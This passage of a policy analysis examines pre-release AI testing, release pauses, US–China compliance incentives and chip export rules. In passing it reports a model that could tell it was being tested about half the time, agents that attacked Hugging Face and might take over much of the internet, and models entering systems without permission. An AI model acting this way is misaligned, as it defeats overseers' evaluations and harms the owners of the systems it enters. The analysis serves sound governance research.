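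None of these figures measures one country's full advantage over the other. UK AISI compares open models with closed ones, and in only one field. Testers can't include models that companies or armed forces keep private. A score also doesn't show how fast the follower would catch up if the leader slowed down. A company that trains its models partly on the answers of a competitor's models would have to wait for the competitor's release too, so the leader might lose less than the table suggests.

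Amodei also says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If only one of them delays a model for testing, it could lose more of its lead over an American competitor than the United States loses of its lead over China. The company therefore has a reason to resist a delay that its government might accept, unless its American competitors have to wait too.

A test can also set a company back much further if the company has to stop training its next model until the test ends. If training continues, every model arrives 21 days late, and the company's lead shrinks by 21 days once. If training stops, the delays add up. With three new models a year, the company would fall 63 days further behind each year, which is about half of a four-month lead. A ban on using a new model inside the company could have a similar effect, because developers now use each model to help build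 the next.

Running official tests at the same time as the company's own reduces the delay. Suppose the company's tests take 14 days and the official tests take 21. If both start on the same day, the official tests add only seven days to the schedule, or about 6% of a four-month lead and 3% of a seven-month one.

### Ways to shorten the wait

| Method | How it saves time | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
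| Capability threshold | Only the most capable models wait | Gradual improvement, and dangers that the threshold doesn't measure |
| Early access | Testers start before the model is finished | Changes that the developer makes afterwards |
| Reuse of results | Several governments rely on one test | Faults that appear only in another language or use; a mistake by the first tester |
| Fixed deadline | Companies can plan a release date | Anything that takes longer to find |
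| Exemption for small developers | Small companies avoid the expense | A dangerous model from a small company |

The June order uses a threshold to determine which models it covers. Federal agencies had 60 days to devise a classified way of measuring cyber skills and decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Sacks said the order was meant only for models that show a marked jump in those skills, such as Mythos, not for every new version of an existing model.

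A developer could avoid triggering such a threshold by improving its model in small steps. Suppose that an improvement of 10 points triggers a test, and a developer releases four versions, each 4 points better than the one before. None triggers a test, although the last is 16 points above the starting model. Comparing each version with the last one that officials tested would solve this problem. A threshold based on cyber skills would still miss a model whose only dangerous improvement was in biology.

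Early access works best if testers know the company well. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access". These evaluators could examine a model during training and then repeat only the most important tests on the finished version. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

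It can also give officials influence over who gets a new model. The June order gives federal agencies a role in choosing the trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, warned that an administration could use this power against companies it is in conflict with.

Reusing results would save the most time if many governments wanted tests. Three 30-day reviews take 90 days if done one after another, but 30 days if all three governments accept the same review. This requires a tester that all the governments trust and that developers will give access to their models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for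 the second time in a month. If the institute cannot test the newest American models, it will have no results on them for other governments to reuse.

A deadline protects companies from testers who never finish, but gives companies a reason to delay access. The two governments could count the time only from when the testers have a working model, and allow one short extension if the testers describe a specific danger in writing. They would also have to agree that a model counts as "not fully tested" if the testers have reported nothing by the deadline, since a company might otherwise advertise the lack of a report as approval.

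Small developers have a good case for relief from testing requirements, because the fixed costs take a larger share of their budgets. But a company with 20 employees can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. Governments could exempt small companies from fees and paperwork while still running a short test on any model that appears capable of serious harm.

### The pauses of 2026

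Supporters of testing argue that it saves time overall, because finding a danger early prevents a longer stoppage later. They cite the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the summer OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). The safety testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. They told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

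Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. The blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably cost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 30 November he announced several more delays, which news reports sometimes confused. Johnson connects a six-week delay with the release of a model, but most reports connect it with the start of training for the next one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* keeps the measures apart:

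- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says it will wait until it has improved its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.
- It has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.
- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. But Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches thinks the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

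These cases show that companies sometimes judge a long delay worthwhile, but they are weak evidence that tests prevent pauses. OpenAI paused after discovering what Astra could do, so examining the model led to the pause. Earlier tests might have shortened it or only made it start sooner.

Suppose a test adds d days to each release and lowers the probability of a T-day stoppage by r. Testing then prevents an average of rT days of stoppage, so it saves time on average if rT is greater than d, or equivalently if r is greater than d/T.

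| Days added by each test | To prevent a six-week stoppage | To prevent a four-month stoppage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 17 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| 21 | 50 percentage points | 17 percentage points |

A three-week test saves time only if it prevents a six-week stoppage in at least half of all releases, which is a lot to expect. A one-week test needs to prevent such a stoppage only about once in six releases. This calculation includes only the company's time, though. A test could also prevent harm to people outside the company, which may be a better reason to wait.

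### Should development itself slow down?

Trump mainly objects to compulsory rules. At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen he rejected "anything to control or stifle" AI, as VOA reports, but he also told the meeting that "we have to watch it", and he signed the June order. He has also said that "whoever wins AI wins". If that is right, even 10% of a lead could be too much to give up, and a voluntary scheme has the advantage of letting a company skip the wait when a competitor is close.

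However, a voluntary scheme is least reliable in a close race. As 80,000 Hours points out, a company that holds back a model gives its competitors time to win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

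Amodei and the signatories of the public statement "Pacing the Frontier" want to slow development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. He says AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

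He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but he doesn't propose that they stop training. He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

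Tests before release can't provide that much time. A year is about 17 waits of 21 days, and those waits would hardly slow training if companies kept building the next model in the meantime. By Amodei's own estimate, a year or two is also at least as long as the whole American lead, so the United States couldn't slow down that much and expect to stay ahead unless something slowed Chinese developers too.

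Amodei therefore combines the proposal with measures against China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports export controls on chips, stronger protection against distillation, and talks with Beijing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related criticism using a mathematical model of a two-sided race. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower speeds up to overtake it. According to the newspaper, this changes when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect.

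In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace of development. Amodei suggested slowing development by either limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or blocking a new model's training and release until its safeguards are ready. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making safer models. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at the point where Anthropic now waits 14.

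Such limits are hard to check. The New Indian Express observes that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference, if China and the United States both accepted them.

Other critics distrust Amodei himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. The November proposals would let regulators block a model, which partly addresses this concern. Thezvi would go further than Amodei. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that mandatory tests will achieve little unless someone can act on a bad result.

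### Evidence that could change minds

To settle how long official tests delay releases, developers could record their planned release dates with an outside evaluator before testing begins. After about ten models, everyone would know the usual delay. Trump and Sacks's argument that testing destroys the American lead would be weak if that delay were three or four days, but much stronger if it were 60.

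Researchers could find out whether tests prevent stoppages by comparing models just above the testing threshold with models just below it, since the two groups should be similar except for the test. If the tested models later caused fewer accidents and emergency pauses, the test probably helped. Companies release so few frontier models that this comparison could take years.

The claim about pacing needs different evidence, because it depends on whether developers use the extra time well. Anthropic's six-week delay allows a small experiment. An outside evaluator could give the model that starts training in January the same tests as its predecessor, and count how often each enters a system without permission. A large drop in unauthorized entries wouldn't prove that the delay caused it, since the company changes many things between models. But if several delays brought no improvement, a longer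 slowdown would be hard to defend. If safety improved during each delay and then fell behind again as abilities grew, tests before release would clearly not be enough.

Researchers could also check whether rivals catch up when a leader waits. An obvious case is the four months in which Anthropic held back Mythos. UK AISI's estimate of the gap shrank between 2025 and 2026, but the pause may not have been the cause, because the estimate covers models from many companies and Chinese developers were improving anyway. Researchers would learn more by comparing the gap before and after several pauses.

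## Giving each side reason to keep its word

A government that delays the release of its country's models for testing will want some assurance that its rival is doing the same. No court can order the United States or China to run a test, and either could leave an agreement at any time. Each will keep a promise only while it expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

Governments can change that calculation by moving in small steps, making sacrifices that a government planning to cheat wouldn't make, checking on each other, putting their promises into domestic law, inviting outside witnesses and saying in advance how they will respond to a breach.

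### Why the next round matters

In the earlier one-round example, when each country loses L = 10 in an accident, each does better by skipping its tests, whatever the other does. Now suppose the two countries face the same choice with every new generation of models. In each round, each gets 4.8 if both test and 3.2 if both skip. A country that skips while its rival tests gets 5.8.

Both countries promise to test their AI models until one catches the other skipping tests, after which neither will test again. The threat to stop is believable because a country that expects the other to skip tests does best by skipping them too.

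Let d be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with the present one, and q the chance that its rival detects skipping in a round. Skipping once gains a country 5.8 − 4.8, or 1 point. If the rival finds out, the country loses 4.8 − 3.2, or 1.6 points, in every later round. Those rounds have weights of d, d², d³ and so on, which add up to d/(1 − d). The country keeps its word if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

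q × (4.8 − 3.2) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 5.8 − 4.8.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives

d × q × (4.8 − 3.2) ≥ (1 − d) × (5.8 − 4.8).

If skipping once doesn't pay, skipping repeatedly doesn't either, because the country faces the same choice each time.

| Weight of the next round (d) | Further rounds expected | Detection needed (q) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 19 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16% |
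| 0.5 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Impossible |

The middle column is for a government that cares equally about every round but isn't sure there will be another. If it thinks there is an even chance that someone will win the race before the next round, its d is 0.5, and its rival must be able to catch it cheating about 63% of the time. If its d is below about 0.38, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Frudd reports that Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump gave no date, but a leader who believes this and expects the race to end soon has little reason to protect an agreement.

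A known final round is worse still. Neither country would test in that round, because the other could not punish it afterwards for failing to. Neither would then have a reason to test in the round before, and the same logic applies to every earlier round.

The two governments may also differ in how much they value later rounds. If d is 0.5 for the United States and 0.9 for China, China needs a 63% chance of catching an American breach, while the United States needs only a 7% chance of catching a Chinese one. Equal inspection rights would then have to be extensive enough to deter the United States, the less patient side.

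### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly built up a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but they couldn't inspect the site. Much of the programme came to light only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force,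 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

Earlier detection might not have been enough. During the 1980s, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaching the convention, but the United States stayed in it and didn't restart its own programme. That was probably wise, but it meant Soviet leaders risked little by carrying on. In the model, q therefore has to be the chance that a rival both detects a breach and responds to it.

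The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, and inspectors from the other side counted them and watched their destruction. At first, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. Each also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

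The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), also from 1991, limited long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads. It combined inspections with a promise by each side not to interfere with the other's satellites. Russia and the United States both met its final limits by the 2001 deadline.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at a factory gate might have missed a secret flight test anyway, so the end of inspections doesn't explain the dispute by itself.

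Inspections were not the only reason the missile treaties did better than the biological one. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the missile treaties to succeed. Missiles are also large, and a missile factory has few innocent uses, while a vaccine plant can be hard to tell from a weapons plant. AI is closer to biology in this respect, since a model is easy to copy and the same data centre can train it or serve customers.

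Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. AI developers could raise both objections to inspections of their own laboratories, so methods of proving results without exposing models matter politically as well as technically.

TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the November understanding on military AI, which makes it more like the biological weapons convention than the missile treaties. Because the chance of detecting a violation (q) is near zero, the promise depends on each side wanting human control for its own reasons.

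### Answering a breach

Ending cooperation forever is a strong deterrent, but it makes mistakes very expensive. Let f be the chance in each round that a false alarm ends the agreement although both countries have tested. The condition becomes

d × (q − f) × 1.6 ≥ (1 − d + df) × 1.

With d at 0.9 and f at 5%, the required detection rate rises from 7% to about 15%. A false alarm would also end the agreement after 20 rounds on average.

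A temporary suspension does less damage when the accusation is wrong, but deters less. The table shows how likely detection must be if both countries stop testing for a fixed number of rounds and then resume, assuming no false alarms.

| Length of the suspension | Detection needed at d = 0.9 | Detection needed at d = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One round | 69% | Impossible |
| Three rounds | 26% | 71% |
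| Five rounds | 17% | 65% |
| Permanent | 7% | 63% |

A long suspension deters a patient government much more than a short one does. Extending a suspension beyond a few rounds does little to deter an impatient government, because it gives little weight to later losses.

Copying the model's suspension literally would also be a poor response. If China abandoned some of its tests, the United States wouldn't make itself safer by abandoning its own. It would do better to withhold something China values, such as test results or advice on methods. The response should be clear enough for the other side to predict and small enough that a government would carry it out.

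The United States once got a treaty violation corrected by withholding new agreements. In 1983 its satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence didn't allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty but later said it wouldn't conclude new agreements on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

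For AI tests, the two governments could agree on a series of responses before they exchange any results. This one is invented:

| What one side finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| A late or missing result | A written question, with an answer due in 14 days |
| A result that doesn't match a rerun | A second rerun in front of an outside witness |
| Proof that a developer skipped an agreed test | No exchange of results for three rounds |
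| Proof that a government knew and hid it | An end to the exchange, and publication of the evidence |

The incident channel should stay open throughout, because a government that has just caught its rival lying needs a way to ask whether the next intrusion is an attack.

### Small steps and sacrifices

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in the early 1960s that one side in a conflict should make a small concession, announce it and invite the other to match it. If the other did, the first side could go further. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The promise was easy to check, and it left the United States free to test again if another state did. Washington, Moscow and London signed a ban on such tests two months later, though they had been negotiating one for years.

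Frequent small exchanges also make cheating less attractive. Suppose a government gives next year half the weight of this year. With one check a year, its rival must detect skipping 63% of the time to deter it. If the rival checks every quarter and can respond at once, each check needs to succeed only about 12% of the time, which gives a full year of skipping about a 40% chance of discovery. The required detection rate falls because the rival can cut off the benefits of cheating sooner.

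Before the first round, neither side knows how patient the other is. A costly signal is an action that a government would find worthwhile if it meant to keep its word, but too expensive if it meant to cheat. The example can show how large such a sacrifice would have to be. For a government with a d of 0.9, lasting mutual testing is worth 1.6/(1 − 0.9), or 16 points, more than mutual skipping. A government with a d of 0.5 that plans to cheat gains 5.8 − 3.2, or 2.6 points, in each round until the rival catches it. If the rival detects 30% of breaches, the cheat can expect

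2.6/(1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 4 points.

A sacrifice of 5 points would therefore make sense for the patient government but not for the cheat. If detection were much weaker, the cheat could expect to gain more and might make the sacrifice too, so signals work best alongside inspections.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had never done for another leader. A leader who planned to skip every safety test could have made the same gesture. A country would give up more by delaying a valuable model, publishing results that embarrass its own developers, or giving outside evaluators real access.

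The other side has to see the sacrifice and believe it is real. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the American programme had ended. Soviet officials had no way to confirm that it had.

### Domestic law and outside witnesses

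A law that punishes developers for skipping tests lowers the reward for breaking an international promise. If fines and lawsuits took away half of the 1-point gain, the detection needed would halve, to about 31% at a d of 0.5. A law also gives whistleblowers a specific violation to report. The White House accord can't do this because it carries no penalties. California's law carries penalties, but it only requires developers to follow safety plans they write themselves.

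Chinese regulators have more power over public AI services, but foreigners can see less of how the regulators use that power. A published record of launches that regulators have stopped over dangerous capabilities would persuade American officials more than a new regulation would.

Outside witnesses could help establish facts that either government might deny. A tester from a third country could confirm that a test took place, keep a sealed copy of the rules and attend disputed reruns. The Security Council would be a bad judge for the same reason as in 1979, since both the United States and China have a veto. If a smaller panel could publish its findings without either government's approval, a breach would at least damage the offender's standing with other countries, some of which buy AI services from both powers.

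### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they can't buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier of advanced American chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, and chips already in place can become subject to it if their use changes.

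The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies.

It could matter a great deal to Chinese developers. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. The article notes that the effect will depend on enforcement.

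It is less clear whether the rule broke a promise. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer had excluded chips and chipmaking equipment from the September talks, so American officials can say they never offered restraint. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the leaders' "important consensus" and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Two governments can't apply a stated response to a breach if they disagree about whether it occurred. Safety promises would therefore need a written list of what they cover and exclude.

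The ministry didn't say what the countermeasures would be or when they would begin. China's next steps were restrained. *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (Anews, 2026) reports that the talks went ahead in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. On the 24th, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting the suspension lapse.

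The extension lasts only two months, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was separating the chip dispute from the trade truce but retaining a "re-escalation switch". Xi may also want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, so his restraint isn't necessarily a reward for American behaviour.

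On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry listed other American measures that it objected to, including sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and tighter limits on investment, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Several deadlines follow in the new year:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
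| 10 January | The tariff truce ends, along with China's pause on further rare-earth controls |
| 19 January | Public comments on the chip rule close |
| 27 January | China's suspension of its minerals ban ends |
| About 17 February | Data centres that already serve Chinese companies run out of time to get licences |

A similar quarrel in 2025 ended in a compromise. The United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September, China responded with sweeping rare-earth controls in October, and both then shelved their measures, according to CNA. Retaliation may have helped, because each side could offer to withdraw something that hurt the other. Countries have less to trade in safety talks, since one that stopped reporting accidents would also endanger itself.

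### Two presidents and a new Congress

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would "never have a problem" while both men remained in charge, CNA reports. This may reassure Xi about the next two years but is a reason to worry about the years after. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If officials expect the AI talks to end with it, they face the problem of a known final round. Xi's tenure has no fixed end date, and The Straits Times reports that observers widely expect him to secure a fourth term in 2027.

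Trump's position at home has already weakened because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The new Congress meets in January. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship.

Congress could weaken the talks by tightening the chip controls further. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the timing of the November rule to predictions of intense congressional oversight. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such measures would probably be a "pretty big red line" for Beijing.

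But some Democrats also want stricter AI rules at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to restrain frontier laboratories and urgently pause advanced AI development, VOA reports. A law requiring tests would make an American promise on testing more believable in Beijing, even if the same Congress voted for tougher chip controls. Trump could veto either measure. He has said he is open to "reasonable" AI regulations, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports.

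An agreement can outlast a president if enough people have a stake in it. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and four later presidents kept it before Trump withdrew. A treaty on AI would need two-thirds of the Senate, which seems far out of reach. An understanding between presidents needs no vote, but the next president can drop it just as easily, as Trump dropped Biden's executive order.

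Regular work between officials is a more modest safeguard. Military talks continued through November despite the chip dispute, but a planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times. The AI talks have a similar weakness. Guo told CNA that Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and don't know whom they can talk to. She thinks AI safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Named technical contacts on both sides, with authority to continue routine exchanges between summits, would make the work depend less on who is winning the fight in Washington.

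### Should safety depend on trade and chips?

The same negotiators already handle AI safety and trade, because the two governments hold the AI dialogue under their trade consultations. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department describes its chip export rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent therefore leads both the AI talks and the Treasury, which helped write the restrictions.

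Deliberately linking trade to AI safety promises would give each side more to lose by breaking them. China wants better access to chips, and the United States wants minerals and sales of farm goods. Officials will review licence applications under the new rule case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Washington could therefore approve more applications while China kept a safety promise and fewer after a breach. It could also require an outside test of any model that a Chinese company trained on the rented chips.

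Chips may be a weaker inducement than they appear. AsiaOne reports that, according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because they are trying to develop their own. Chips good enough to change Beijing's mind might also help Chinese developers catch up. And a condition that applied only to Chinese companies would look to Beijing like the trap its officials already suspect.

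The other danger is that a quarrel over soybeans or tariffs could stop safety work that had nothing to do with it. Suppose that a breach would also cost a country trade benefits worth 1 point in every later round, but that a trade quarrel could end the whole arrangement in any round, even if nobody had cheated. The detection needed would then be:

| Arrangement | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
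| Safety kept separate from trade | 7% | 63% |
| Linked, and trade quarrels never end it | 4% | 38% |
| Linked, with a 20% chance in each round that a quarrel ends it | 15% | 58% |

For patient governments, linking strengthens promises only if the chance of a quarrel ending the arrangement is below about 6% a round. For impatient governments, that chance can be as high as about 24%, because they care less about losing later rounds and need the extra penalty more. The tariff dispute of late November suggests that the risk between Washington and Beijing isn't small.

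Easy trade deals could still help without being formally linked to safety promises. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group thinks the two sides may begin with farm trade because success there can build trust. Without a formal link, a failed farm deal wouldn't release either government from a safety promise.

How closely to link safety commitments to other subjects, such as trade, also depends on what each side has promised. Incident warnings and simple exchanges of testing methods serve both countries even during a trade war, so neither government gains by making them conditional. But each government would be strongly tempted to break a promise to delay or restrict a valuable model, so each might reasonably want the promise tied to a concession outside safety that it could withdraw if the other side broke its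 word.
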